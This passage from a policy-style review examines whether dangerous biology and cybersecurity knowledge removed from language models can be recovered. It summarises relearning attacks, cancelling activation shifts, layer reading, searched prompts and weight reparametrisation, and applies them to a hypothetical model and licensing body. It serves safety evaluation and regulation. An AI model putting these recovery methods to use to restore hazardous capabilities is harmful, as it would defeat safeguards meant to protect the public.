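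Similarity in wording is calculated by counting the fewest single-character changes that turn one sentence into another, dividing by the length of the longer sentence, and subtracting the result from one. "Cat" and "cart" differ by one insertion and the longer word has four letters, so their similarity is 0.75. The similarly worded questions had an average similarity of 0.45 to the unlearned ones, compared with 0.23 for the questions about the same authors.

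Yoon and colleagues attribute the result to the form of the answers, which all began with a stock phrase such as "The full name of the author is", followed by a name. Unlearning lowered the probability of the phrase much more than that of the name. When the researchers supplied the phrase, the unlearned model completed it with the right name about 90% of the time. Fine-tuning on similarly worded questions made the phrase probable again, and the model gave the names again. When the researchers reworded the forget set in many different ways before unlearning, so that there was no single phrase to suppress, fine-tuning eventually stopped recovering the names.

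They found the same pattern with knowledge from a model's original training. They made Llama 2 7B unlearn facts about Harry Potter, then tested it on ten trivia questions. Fine-tuning on passages about Harry Potter had little effect, even though the passages contained full or partial answers to five of the questions. Fine-tuning on similarly worded trivia about other fictional worlds, such as Frodo Baggins's birthday, sometimes restored the model's score to its original level or higher. The test was very small, and another language model marked the answers.

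Yoon and colleagues also found two flaws in the BLUR comparison. The datasets on closer topics were sometimes larger, so the model trained on them for longer, and BLUR measured recovery only once, at the end of training. When they gave each dataset the same amount of training and used the highest score reached during it, most of the advantage of a closer topic disappeared. In the Harry Potter version, Latin filler text worked about as well as text about Harry Potter.

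The case that sentence structure explains recovery is strong where the forget set consists of near-identical questions. It is weaker for hazardous biology, where the forget set is a collection of research papers that vary much more in wording. The non-hazardous biology papers used to defeat K-FADE resemble that forget set in both topic and style, so either could explain McKinney and colleagues' result.

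Even so, a provider that sells fine-tuning should not rely on screening customers' data by topic. Yoon and colleagues point out that requests with harmless content but a risky structure are harder to detect, and that refusing them all would drive away legitimate customers. The hospital firm's records would probably pass a search for dangerous pathogens. But they might still be written much like the laboratory reports in Larch's forget set, which is a reason to test the fine-tuned model as well as the data.

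Yoon and colleagues compared unlearning with training a model to decline or to reply that it doesn't know. The models trained to refuse stopped giving the names sooner, but they regained nearly all of them after very little retraining, while the unlearned models regained fewer. Unlearning is therefore a somewhat better safeguard than refusal, even where it falls well short of erasure.

### Why the changes reverse so easily

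*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general explanation by studying how unlearning and retraining change a model's internal representations. Each representation is a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. The points for many different pieces of text spread widely in a few directions, called the dominant components, and only narrowly in all the others, called the minor components.

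In Llama 3.1 8B, Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning moves the representations mostly along the dominant components. Retraining then reverses those movements, often by more than 90%, and reverses movements along the minor components much less. They derive an approximate formula for this:

$$R_j \approx 1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_j^2\,T}$$

$R_j$ is the share of the change along component $j$ that retraining reverses, $\sigma_j^2$ is the variance of the points along that component, $T$ is the amount of retraining, and $c$ is a positive constant. Retraining that reverses 90% of the change along a dominant component reverses only about 2% of the change along a minor component with one hundredth of the variance.

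Xiao and colleagues suggest that dominant components encode features that many texts share, such as topics and sentence patterns, while minor components encode what is particular to each text. Retraining on some of the removed facts pushes the shared features back towards their old values, which helps the model express the other facts too. This fits Deeb and Roger's findings and the role of sentence structure in the experiments on invented authors. The derivation treats the model's response to small weight changes as linear, which is a considerable simplification, so the formula is better for explaining recovery than for predicting how long a particular removal will last.

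If the explanation is right, a method that avoids the dominant components should last longer. Xiao and colleagues built such a method, minor component unlearning (MCU), which leaves out the dominant components when calculating the forget term. They added it to RMU and to MLP Breaking, a method that makes the outputs of certain parts of each layer as unlike the originals as possible. They also combined it with CIR, an existing technique that filters dominant directions out of each change to the weights. They then ran Deeb and Roger's test. The figures below are the percentages of WMDP questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly before removal, after removal and after retraining.

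| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 57.6 → 28.7 → 54.6 | 64.0 → 26.7 → 49.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 57.6 → 28.8 → 53.9 | 64.0 → 28.0 → 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 57.6 → 27.3 → 55.8 | 64.0 → 29.9 → 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 57.6 → 26.0 → 52.0 | 64.0 → 29.1 → 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 57.6 → 20.2 → 37.2 | 64.0 → 22.1 → 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 57.6 → 25.9 → 31.6 | 64.0 → 22.8 → 26.4 |

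RMU and MLP Breaking both fail badly on their own, and MCU alone barely helps. It lowers the scores after retraining by 0.7 to 3.8 points. For comparison, Deeb and Roger put the uncertainty in their own version of the test at up to about 5.5 points. CIR makes the biggest difference, and adding MCU to it lowers the final scores by a further 5.6 points in cybersecurity and 3.3 in biology. These gains are modest, but chance is an unlikely explanation, because MCU lowered the score after retraining in all twelve comparisons in Xiao and colleagues' main results, which also cover a set of historical dates.

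Xiao and colleagues emphasise the gap between the scores after removal and after retraining. In cybersecurity, adding MCU to MLP Breaking with CIR shrinks this gap from 17.0 points to 5.7. About half of the improvement comes from a higher score after removal (25.9% instead of 20.2%), which has nothing to do with resisting recovery. A licensing body should look at the score after retraining, because it measures the capability that a person who retrains the model would obtain.

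There is better evidence that the dominant components themselves matter. Xiao and colleagues repeated the cybersecurity test but had the method ignore an equal number of middling or randomly chosen directions instead of the dominant ones. The scores after retraining were 36.9% and 37.6% respectively, about the same as the 37.2% without MCU. Only ignoring the dominant components lowered the score, to 31.6%.

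The combined method also did little damage to the model's general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, the general-knowledge test, fell from 65.1% to 64.7% after the cybersecurity removal, whereas RMU alone brought it down to 52.8%. But the results depend on tuning. With the fewest dominant components excluded, the biology score after retraining was 36.7%, worse than without MCU. Xiao and colleagues say they concentrated on retraining and that other ways of recovering knowledge may need additional defences.

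### From quiz answers to capabilities

The main results in all four studies come from models with seven or eight billion weights. Xiao and colleagues found that MCU also helped on two other models of similar size. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is roughly fifteen times as large, and the effect of size on recovery is uncertain. A larger model might store the same fact in more places, so that unlearning misses more of it. It might also keep dangerous and harmless knowledge further apart, which would make removal cleaner. A licensing body should not assume that an 88% recovery rate, or a reassuring 26.4%, holds for a frontier model without running the test on that model.

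The tests also measure only factual knowledge, as WMDP does. A model could regain every answer and still be unable to plan the work, or it could regain a useful skill that the tests don't measure.

Deeb and Roger's method cannot easily fill that gap, because it needs facts that are independent of one another. They kept only 785 of the 3,260 WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity after removing those that tested a skill or overlapped with others, and they acknowledge that this filter was very aggressive. They say the method does not cover unlearning capabilities such as coding. Someone who practises some programming or experiment-design problems gets better at others, so improvement on new problems doesn't show that the skill was there all along.

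A tester could avoid this problem by applying the same fine-tuning to a comparison model that never had the skill. Yoon and colleagues had such a model because they used invented authors. For Larch, the closest equivalent would be a second version trained from scratch on filtered data, which would cost about as much as training Larch did.

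## Recovery through internal representations

In this kind of test, the tester leaves the model's weights unchanged and works on its internal representations while it answers a question. The tester can read an answer from the middle layers that does not appear in the final output, or alter the representations to undo what unlearning did to them. Because the tester never trains the model, the test cannot have taught it anything, so no comparison model is needed.

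In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) applied both to models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge. They count a removal as failed if anyone can regain significant accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data largely unrelated to the removed knowledge. Researchers were still reusing the paper's tests in 2026.

### Reading an answer from a middle layer

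A language model's last layer produces a list of numbers, which the model converts into a probability for every possible next word. A tester can apply the same conversion to the list from a middle layer and see roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. In the original Zephyr-7B, which has 32 layers, Łucki and colleagues could read the right answers to WMDP biology questions at layer 19. If an unlearning method changed only the layers after that, a tester could still read the answers at layer 19, even though they would be missing from the model's final output.

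Some unlearning leaves traces of the removed facts in a model's internal representations. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) compares unlearning at different depths. Unlearning that targeted layer 30 left the removed facts about as readable as before. Targeting layers 9 and 16 reduced recall of those facts to 1.50% in English and 1.18% in Hindi.

*TULIP* (2026) describes a removal method that uses the same kind of reading during training. For each hazardous input, the method estimates the layer at which the answer forms and applies the forget term there, which is a sensible way to avoid changing only the layers that express the answer. But once a developer has trained a model to pass this reading, the reading is no longer independent evidence that the removal worked.

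### Cancelling a shift

Methods such as RMU push the activations for all hazardous text in roughly the same direction. A tester can estimate this direction by comparing the average activations of the original and unlearned models, then remove it from the activations while the unlearned model runs.

Suppose a layer holds only three numbers per token. Before unlearning, it produced $(3, 1, 0)$ for one hazardous question and $(-2, 4, 0)$ for another. After unlearning, it produces $(3, 1, 10)$ and $(-2, 4, 10)$. The large third number disrupts the later layers, so the model writes nonsense in both cases. But the first two numbers still distinguish the questions, and setting the third to zero restores the original values.

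If unlearning had instead turned both lists into $(6, 8, 10)$, setting the third number to zero would leave $(6, 8, 0)$ for both, and the questions would be indistinguishable in that layer. RMU is meant to produce this second case by mapping all hazardous text to a single point, but its test results suggest that the actual outcome is much closer to the first case.

In a real model the shift is spread over thousands of numbers, and cancelling it also removes whatever the original model had along that direction. With RMU this should do little damage, because a random direction rarely lines up with one the model uses. Methods that don't aim for a fixed target may also be vulnerable. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly moves representations along a few dominant components, so a single direction in each layer may capture much of the change.

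A large recovery under this test is strong evidence of suppression, because the tester applies the same correction to every question. A fixed correction contains no information about which option is right for each of WMDP's 1,273 biology questions. At most, it could make the model favour one letter, which would score about 25%. If the score rises far above that, the answers must have come from the weights.

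### Scores before and after

Łucki and colleagues tested three versions of Zephyr-7B. Two had been through unlearning, one with RMU and one with NPO. They had trained the third to prefer a refusal to the right answer, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of safety training. The original model scored 64.4% on WMDP biology.

| Method | WMDP biology after removal | Read from the best layer | After cancelling the shift | MMLU before and after cancelling |
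|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9 | 31.8 | 64.7 | 57.1 → 57.3 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 38.6 | 45.1 | 52.1 → 45.6 |
| DPO | 27.9 | 48.2 | 50.7 | 49.7 → 46.7 |

RMU appears to remove knowledge most thoroughly when the tester only reads the layers, but cancelling the shift it causes in the representations restores the model's whole score. A low reading therefore doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. *Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* treats its near-zero readings as confirmation of removal, which is too strong a conclusion without a test that also alters the representations.

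NPO resisted cancelling best. After correcting for guessing, cancelling restored about half of the original model's knowledge in the NPO model and about two thirds in the DPO model. Łucki and colleagues see signs of deep unlearning in NPO. However, fine-tuning on related but non-hazardous biology fully restored the capability in all three models, so the half that cancelling did not restore in the NPO model was probably still in its weights. NPO also damaged general knowledge more than RMU did.

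Cancelling can also break the model under test. On the cybersecurity version of the NPO model, it lowered the WMDP score from 32.7% to 23.4%, but also lowered the MMLU score to 25.6%, about what guessing would give. Since the model could no longer answer ordinary questions either, its low WMDP score is not evidence about its hazardous knowledge.

Dang and colleagues repeated these tests on four versions of Zephyr-7B they had treated with their variant of RMU. Reading the layers recovered nothing, but cancelling the shift raised the biology scores from 26.2–29.7% to 62.5–63.8%, compared with 63.9% for the original model. Two of the four had regained almost nothing after a very small amount of fine-tuning, so a licensing body that relied on that test alone would have passed them.

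The correction for biology also worked for cybersecurity. It raised the four models' cybersecurity scores from 25.3–27.2% to 40.1–42.3%, close to the original 43.3%. Dang and colleagues had removed both subjects in the same training run, which probably shifted the internal representations of both in the same way. If a developer removes several dangerous capabilities together, one correction may therefore restore them all.

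### Recovery across languages

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B facts about invented authors, then made the models unlearn them. They found that unlearning left the early and middle layers largely intact and mainly changed the later ones. A single direction, applied while the model ran, recovered 50% of the unlearned knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The direction worked across languages, so it probably did not contain the wording of the answers.

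These results are weaker evidence about Larch than the figures make them appear, because the main removal method was a form of refusal training and the models learned the facts through fine-tuning rather than in their original training.

When Xiang and colleagues taught Qwen the facts in Turkish and made it unlearn them in English, its score on Turkish questions fell only from 99 to 44. If Larch learned about pathogens in several languages and its forget set was entirely in English, people might still be able to get some of the knowledge simply by asking in another language.

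### A method that erases differences

A removal method might be harder to cancel if it erased the information that distinguishes harmful text, instead of adding a shift on top of it. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) proposes such a method, called REPO, which trains the model until a small classifier has trouble telling toxic text from harmless text using only the model's activations.

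An automated tool scored toxicity by estimating how likely a reader is to find a text toxic. GPT-2 Medium, a small and old model, scored 0.513 before any removal. RMU lowered this to 0.363, but cancelling the shift raised it to 0.525, which erased the improvement. Toxicity also rose from 0.206 to 0.308 with REPO, from 0.230 to 0.335 with NPO and from 0.224 to 0.315 with DPO, so about a third of what each of these methods had removed came back. REPO still had the lowest toxicity, but mainly because it started lowest.

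On a newer model, Gemma-2B, cancelling changed no method's score by more than 0.004. Even so, RMU had probably not erased the toxicity, because when Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues briefly fine-tuned the RMU-treated model on toxic text, its score rose from 0.356 to 0.579, above the original model's 0.486. The same fine-tuning raised the REPO-treated model's score only from 0.215 to 0.257. REPO is therefore promising, but toxicity is a way of writing, and a method that removes it may not work on specialist knowledge.

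### Side behaviours

When Dang and colleagues replaced RMU's random direction with a meaningful one, the model gained a matching behaviour on ordinary inputs. In one benign example, it became more truthful.

Pushing Llama-3-8B towards a direction associated with refusal lowered its WMDP score from 58.7% to 31.8% and hardly changed its MMLU score (63.8% before, 62.5% after). But the model now refused every harmless request in the test, which can't be seen from the two benchmark scores alone. The original had refused 3.8% of them. Another direction made Zephyr-7B include Japanese in half of its continuations of English sentences, which the original never did.

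The second method deletes a direction from the activations on hazardous text. Deleting the refusal direction lowered Llama-3-8B's WMDP score to 38.4% and reduced the share of harmful requests it refused from 98.1% to 1.9%. A developer could present the lower WMDP score as proof that the capability had been removed, while releasing a model that refused almost no harmful requests.

Random directions usually had little effect on behaviour, but there were exceptions. In one test, Mistral-7B had to label positive film reviews as positive or negative. After removal with a random direction, it gave neither answer for 93.2% of them, whereas the original model always gave one or the other.

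All these results come from models with seven or eight billion weights, and Dang and colleagues don't claim that this method can control every behaviour. They recommend that developers document the forget set, the retain set and the chosen direction, and submit them for review before deployment. For a model like Larch, the reviewer should also test ordinary behaviour, including how often the model refuses legitimate questions.

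### What the tester needs

Customers of the online service can't run either kind of test, because both require Larch's weights and control over the program that runs them, and customers have neither. The laboratory that holds the weights also controls the program.

The strongest results usually also require the original model from before the removal. Łucki and colleagues tried to estimate the shift without it by comparing the unlearned model's activations on hazardous and harmless text. The RMU model's biology score reached at most 54.6%, compared with 64.9% when they used the original in the same series of tests. The refusal-trained model reached 56.1% either way, and for the NPO model, one substitute worked better than the original. Keeping the original Larch private would therefore make this kind of recovery somewhat harder, but a developer shouldn't rely on that.

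Hosted models are not completely safe either. Łucki and colleagues adapted Li and colleagues' unsuccessful prompt search to RMU and found text that raised the model's biology score from 29.9% to 53.9% when placed before the questions. The search used the model's internals, but anyone can paste in the resulting text. Text found using Larch's published weights might also work on the online service. The same kind of search was much less effective against three of Dang and colleagues' four models, which stayed at or below 33.1%. The fourth reached 41.4%.

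Recovering a model's test score is also far from enough to make the model a usable assistant. In these tests, the model's answer is whichever of the four letters it assigns the highest probability, so a model can score well without being able to write a sensible paragraph. Łucki and colleagues found that the prompts that recovered the most knowledge did not always restore the model's ability to converse. Other prompts did restore it, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. None of these studies tested whether a model could carry out a long task.

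### The same file, a different capability

A licensing body that keeps a copy of the authorised weights can compare it with the weights in use, or compare short codes computed from the two files. This would detect the hospital-software firm's fine-tuning of Larch, but not the cancelling of a shift, which leaves the authorised file unchanged. Someone who cancels a shift changes only the program that runs the model and adds a few lists of numbers that are tiny compared with the weights.

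Once Larch's weights are public, the anonymous group would not need to post its own version of the model. It could share the program and the lists instead, so a model-sharing site that searched for altered copies of Larch would find none. Whether the law would count this as modifying the model is a separate question. In practice, a licensing body would have to test the online service as it runs, with all its surrounding software, and could not test copies on private machines.

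## Does recovery change the real difficulty of repurposing?

Someone who wants an AI system with Larch's pathogen capability doesn't have to get it from Larch. They can recover the capability in Larch, use another model that already has it, or train a new one. For a given actor, the real difficulty of repurposing is the cost of the cheapest of these routes:

$$D = \min(R,\,S,\,T)$$

Here $R$ is the cost of recovering the capability in this model, $S$ is the cost of getting the same capability from another available model, and $T$ is the cost of training a new model from scratch. All three must describe the same actor and level of capability. Capability removal raises $R$ and leaves $S$ and $T$ unchanged. A recovery therefore lowers the real difficulty only if it leaves $R$ below both $S$ and $T$.

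### When removal matters and when it doesn't

Suppose Larch's weights are public and a small, competent group wants the removed capability. The hypothetical costs below cover compute, data, skill and time. If the developer had not removed the capability, the group would pay $1,000, mostly to train away Larch's refusals. The developer believes the removal raises this to $400,000. Training a comparable model from scratch would cost $30 million.

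If no other available model is nearly as capable, the group's best alternative might need $900,000 of extra work. Removal then raises the real difficulty from $1,000 to $400,000, which would stop most small groups.

Now suppose another company has released an open-weight model without removing the capability, and the group could adapt that model for $3,000. Removal then raises the real difficulty only from $1,000 to $3,000, because the group would not spend $400,000 on Larch when it could get the same capability for $3,000. If the other model costs only $500 to adapt, the group would choose it whether or not the capability had been removed from Larch, so removal would leave the real difficulty for this group at $500.

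The answer also depends on the actor. A government laboratory might be able to afford the $30 million, but most criminals could not. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's study of its own open-weight model, assumed an attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. Only $R$ and $S$ matter for that attacker.

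A developer cannot control $S$, which depends on what other companies release. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, warn that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release openly. They cite a 2024 estimate by Epoch AI, a research institute, that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. If only closed models have the pathogen capability when the licensing body authorises Larch, an open-weight model might have it by the time Larch's weights go public a year later. The licensing body would then need to estimate $S$ again.

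A low $S$ is a poor reason to skip removal, however. Suppose two open-weight models each cost $500 to repurpose. If only one developer removes the capability, the real difficulty stays at $500, so each developer can truthfully tell the licensing body that its own removal would be pointless. If both remove it and both removals hold, the real difficulty rises to $400,000. A licensing body that assesses each model separately would leave it at $500.

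### What a recovery reveals and what it changes

Suppose the independent laboratory finds that recovering the capability in its own copy of Larch costs $40,000, mostly for specialists' time, and not the $400,000 previously estimated. If it tells only the developer and the licensing body, Larch is no easier to repurpose than it was before. The laboratory has corrected the estimate without bringing anyone else closer to the capability.

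Publishing the method does lower the difficulty, because other people can skip the search for one and might then need only $5,000. If someone posts a copy of Larch with the capability restored, others need only download it and rent a computer, for perhaps $50. The table shows the real difficulty at each stage once Larch's weights are public, for different prices of the best alternative model.

| Stage | Alternative costs $900,000 | Alternative costs $3,000 | Alternative costs $500 |
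|---|---|---|---|
| Larch without removal | $1,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| After removal, as first estimated | $400,000 | $3,000 | $500 |
| After removal, as the laboratory finds | $40,000 | $3,000 | $500 |
| After someone publishes the method | $5,000 | $3,000 | $500 |
| After someone posts an altered copy | $50 | $50 | $50 |

The laboratory's finding changes the figure only where Larch has no close substitute. The published method also changes it only there, because nobody needs a $5,000 method when another model costs $3,000. A posted copy lowers the difficulty in every column, but the fall from $500 to $50 hardly matters because neither price would deter anyone.

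If the laboratory publishes its method while Larch is still only a hosted model, the difficulty of repurposing it doesn't fall until the developer releases the weights, so the licensing body has time to act.

Researchers can report a recovery without giving others the means to repeat it. Wallace and colleagues described their methods only in outline and kept the altered weights private. O'Brien and colleagues published their filtered models and code, but not the hazardous text they had filtered out. Other researchers find it harder to check a result when they can't repeat the work, but a licensing body could reduce this problem by seeing the details in confidence.

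### What a test can prove

A successful recovery sets an upper limit on recovery cost. If the laboratory restores the capability for $40,000, a group with the same skills and access needs at most $40,000, and may need less if it finds a better method. A less skilled group might need more.

Failed attempts to recover a capability don't set a lower limit on the cost of recovering it. If five teams each spend $100,000 and fail, the licensing body knows that those five methods don't work at that price, but a sixth might work for $500. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their own attacks can show only part of what a more inventive attacker might achieve.

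Failed attempts to recover a capability are still evidence that recovery is difficult, and they count for more when the testers are skilled and use different methods. For example, two of Dang and colleagues' models resisted brief fine-tuning but not an attack that cancelled a shift in their internal representations. Five failed attempts at fine-tuning would therefore be less reassuring than five failed attempts that each used a different kind of attack.

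Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, give this reasoning a precise form. They define recovery time as the number of training updates an attack needs to reach a chosen standard:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A}) = \inf\{t : \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}[\mathcal{L}(\theta_t)] \le \epsilon\}$$

Here $\theta$ is the released weights and $\theta_t$ is the weights after $t$ updates. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the model does on the attacker's data, and $\epsilon$ is the loss at which the attack counts as successful. $\mathcal{A}$ is the attack, including which weights it changes and how it trains them. $\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{A}}$ averages over any random choices in the attack, and $\inf$ gives the smallest $t$ that meets the condition. If the attack never succeeds, the recovery time is infinite.

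An attacker can choose among many attacks, so the recovery time that matters is the shortest one in the whole family $\mathfrak{A}$ of attacks under consideration:

$$\tau^{\epsilon}_{\mathfrak{A}}(\theta) = \inf_{\mathcal{A}\in\mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta;\mathcal{A})$$

Suppose one attack on Larch takes 900 updates, another takes 400 and another never works. The recovery time for this family of attacks is 400 updates. If someone discovers an attack that takes 25, the recovery time drops to 25, although Larch hasn't changed. Adding an attack to the family can never raise the recovery time. A developer's claim that a model withstands a given amount of training is therefore incomplete without a list of the attacks it covers.

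Recovery time also measures only part of what recovery requires, because it leaves out the price of the data, the expertise and any preparation before the first update.

### Why complete removal may not be enough

Deeb and Roger treated removal as complete when the weights carry no information about the right answers. Rosati and colleagues prove that a model in that state won't necessarily take long to recover.

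Their simplest counterexample is a model that multiplies its input by a single weight, $a$. The input is always 1 or −1, and the task is to repeat it. Suppose the developer releases the model with $a = 0$. It outputs 0 every time, so neither its weight nor its output contains any information about the right answer. One training update of a suitable size changes $a$ to 1, and the model then gets every answer right.

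A pathogen capability involves thousands of facts, and no single update could supply them all. The example shows that missing information doesn't guarantee slow recovery in every model, but not that recovery would be fast in Larch.

The other part of the argument is that two sets of weights can produce exactly the same output and still respond differently to training. Take a model that multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$. Weights of 2 and 3 multiply the input by 6, and so do weights of 6 and 1, so no test of the outputs could distinguish the two versions. But a small training update changes the product $ab$ in proportion to $a^2 + b^2$, which is 13 for the first version and 37 for the second. The same update therefore has nearly three times as much effect on the second version.

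Large language models can be rewritten in a similar way without changing their answers. If an attacker can do this with little compute before training begins, a guarantee of slow recovery has to hold even for the version that recovers the capability fastest among those the attacker can produce.

Rosati and colleagues also tested this on BERT-Tiny, a very small language model that had learned a harmless task and then unlearned it. The model took 280 updates to recover, but 25 after they had rewritten its weights in an equivalent form. They report only one such pair of runs.

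The same experiment supports Deeb and Roger's doubts about judging removal by the speed of relearning. The unlearned model took an average of 252 updates to recover the task, while a model that had never learned it needed only about 75.

### The dispute over filtered training data

The best evidence that a developer can make recovery difficult comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained models on data filtered to exclude hazardous biology. The models remained resistant throughout attempts to teach them that biology with up to 10,000 updates and about 300 million tokens of related text. By comparison, safeguards added after the original training usually fail within a few hundred updates.

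Fine-tuning the filtered models on harmless encyclopaedia text did not change their hazardous-biology scores either. Fine-tuning on the same text quickly defeated circuit breaking, a safeguard that, like RMU, disrupts a model's internal representations of hazardous text. The hospital-software firm would therefore be much less likely to restore the capability by accident in a filtered Larch than in an unlearned one.

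O'Brien and colleagues also found weaknesses. Altering the internal representations was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions, but it failed when the model could not compare the answer options. They suspect the altered models had learned tricks for answering multiple-choice questions. No model, filtered or not, withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage that contained the answer.

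They also concede that 10,000 updates is not very many. An attacker who can run 100 updates already has the equipment and expertise to run thousands more. Their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost about $136 at an assumed rental price of $4 per chip-hour.

The data may be the expensive part of repurposing a model. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP datasets and questions cost over $200,000 to make, and estimate that a good collection of training text could take an attacker tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. Genuinely dangerous material might be even harder to assemble. But nobody knows how good the data has to be, and it would become easier for everyone to get once one person posted a suitable collection.

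Rosati and colleagues challenged the result using the same filtered and unfiltered models. They retrained each model on hazardous-biology examples, first in its original form and then in an equivalent form that gives the same answers. The figures below are percentages after retraining, with the spread across three runs.

| Model | Form of the weights | Accuracy on retraining examples | Accuracy on examples held back |
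|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | Original | 68.9 ± 1.8 | 60.0 ± 2.2 |
| Filtered | Original | 58.5 ± 5.0 | 45.3 ± 4.1 |
| Filtered | Equivalent, learns faster | 69.3 ± 4.4 | 54.0 ± 5.0 |
| Unfiltered | Equivalent, learns more slowly | 61.5 ± 7.6 | 42.7 ± 5.4 |

In their original forms, the filtered model was clearly harder to retrain than the unfiltered one. In its faster form, the filtered model matched the unfiltered model on the retraining examples. The unfiltered model in its slower form took a median of 225 updates to reach 60% accuracy on those examples, compared with 150 for the original filtered model. An apparent advantage of filtering can therefore vanish or reverse without any change in the models' initial knowledge. Converting a model to an equivalent form takes little compute and no additional data.

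The result is less damaging to filtering than it first appears. Accuracy on the held-back examples is the better guide to what an attacker gains, because a model can memorise the examples it trains on. By that measure, the faster form cut the filtered model's disadvantage from 14.7 points to 6.0. With three runs and spreads of up to 5 points, the remaining gap could be real or noise. The comparison is also between the filtered model's faster form and the unfiltered model's original form, whereas an attacker would want the fastest form of either model.

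An attacker learns nothing useful from the slower form, since anyone could convert the model back. But it does show that comparing two models in whatever form their developers released them is an unreliable way to measure what filtering achieves.

Rosati and colleagues also trained for only 293 updates, less than 3% of the number in *Deep Ignorance*. Longer training might widen the gap again or close it completely. In their introduction, they call the earlier results "simply artifacts" of how the weights represent the model, which goes further than three short runs can support. Later they limit the conclusion to these runs and this training budget, and say that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack. Their theory also covers only the simplest kind of training, and they acknowledge that other kinds need a separate analysis. No direct reply to the challenge is known.

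Some other evidence favours filtering. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) summarises earlier work in which filtering took orders of magnitude more compute to undo than safeguards added after training. It also describes how Rathi and Radford found that filtering lowered performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models, although their largest had only 1.8 billion weights. *DETER* (2026) followed Rathi and Radford in tuning the attack before measuring how much training a model needs to match an unfiltered one. Tuning makes the comparison fairer because it can offset some of the differences in speed that come from the form of the weights.

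How well filtering works also depends on what the developer removes. Casper and colleagues conclude that removing data on a whole scientific field seems to produce durable safeguards, while removing data on a narrow topic or a general tendency such as toxicity does not. OpenAI filtered hazardous text from the training data for its open-weight model, gpt-oss, and roughly halved the amount of biology in several datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved in this way. Halving the data still leaves a model a lot to learn from, so this result is weak evidence against stricter filters.

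### Tests that may teach the answers

A recovery test can also make removal look less effective than it is. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that some tests put new information into the model and then count it as recovered knowledge.

To check this, they wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. They trained Phi-1.5 on some of the questions, and its accuracy on the others rose significantly. Phi-1.5 is a small model released before TOFU existed, so it couldn't have learned about the authors in its original training. The questions evidently share patterns that help a model guess. A tester who saw the same rise in an unlearned model might wrongly conclude that the model had remembered the authors.

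Feng and colleagues raise a similar worry about the prompts that Łucki and colleagues found by automated search, which could in principle contain the answers. Choosing among four answers takes two bits of information, so getting 55% of 1,300 questions right would take about 1,430 bits. Each prompt had 100 tokens, chosen from a vocabulary of about 32,000, so it could hold about 1,500 bits.

The prompt search probably didn't supply the answers, because it used fewer than ten questions and had no direct way to find the answers to the rest. A related experiment makes this less certain. Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model to memorise the WMDP biology answers, then used seven questions to search for a prompt on that model. Adding this prompt to the original model, which had never been through unlearning, raised its score from 39.9% to 53.8%. The prompt may have passed on some information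 or helped the model use what it already knew. In either case, a higher score with a special prompt doesn't prove that the prompt has reversed unlearning.

The scores also depend on how the answers are assessed. With a prompt of this kind, an unlearned Zephyr-7B scored 53.9% when the testers looked only at which letter it preferred, but 26.3% when they checked the answers it wrote out. Similarly, fine-tuning restored the original score when the testers compared letters, but not when they compared the probabilities of the full answers. This difference was especially clear in models treated with NPO.

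Feng and colleagues recommend that testers set and disclose an "injection budget", a limit on how much new information a test may give the model, and report results in several question formats. Both would help a licensing body, as would a comparison model that never had the knowledge. Their criticism barely applies to recoveries that used unrelated text or a single fixed correction to the internal representations, because neither could supply specialist answers.

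Whether a test taught the model the answers matters a great deal for judging the removal, but much less for estimating recovery cost. If the laboratory can teach the whole capability to a version of Larch that lacks it for $40,000, a malicious group could do the same, and the danger is no smaller because the knowledge had truly been removed. The exception is a test that teaches the model only to guess the right letters on a quiz, which makes it no more useful to the group than it was before.

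### OpenAI's comparison with other models

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is a poor measure of how dangerous someone could make the model by modifying it. Wallace and colleagues instead tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it, and compared the result with other models. Their study estimates both $R$ and $S$.

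They gave themselves the resources of a skilled and well-funded attacker, including OpenAI's own training methods. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to almost zero with little loss of ability. They then trained separate versions for biology and cybersecurity, and compared them with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking) and OpenAI's closed model o3.

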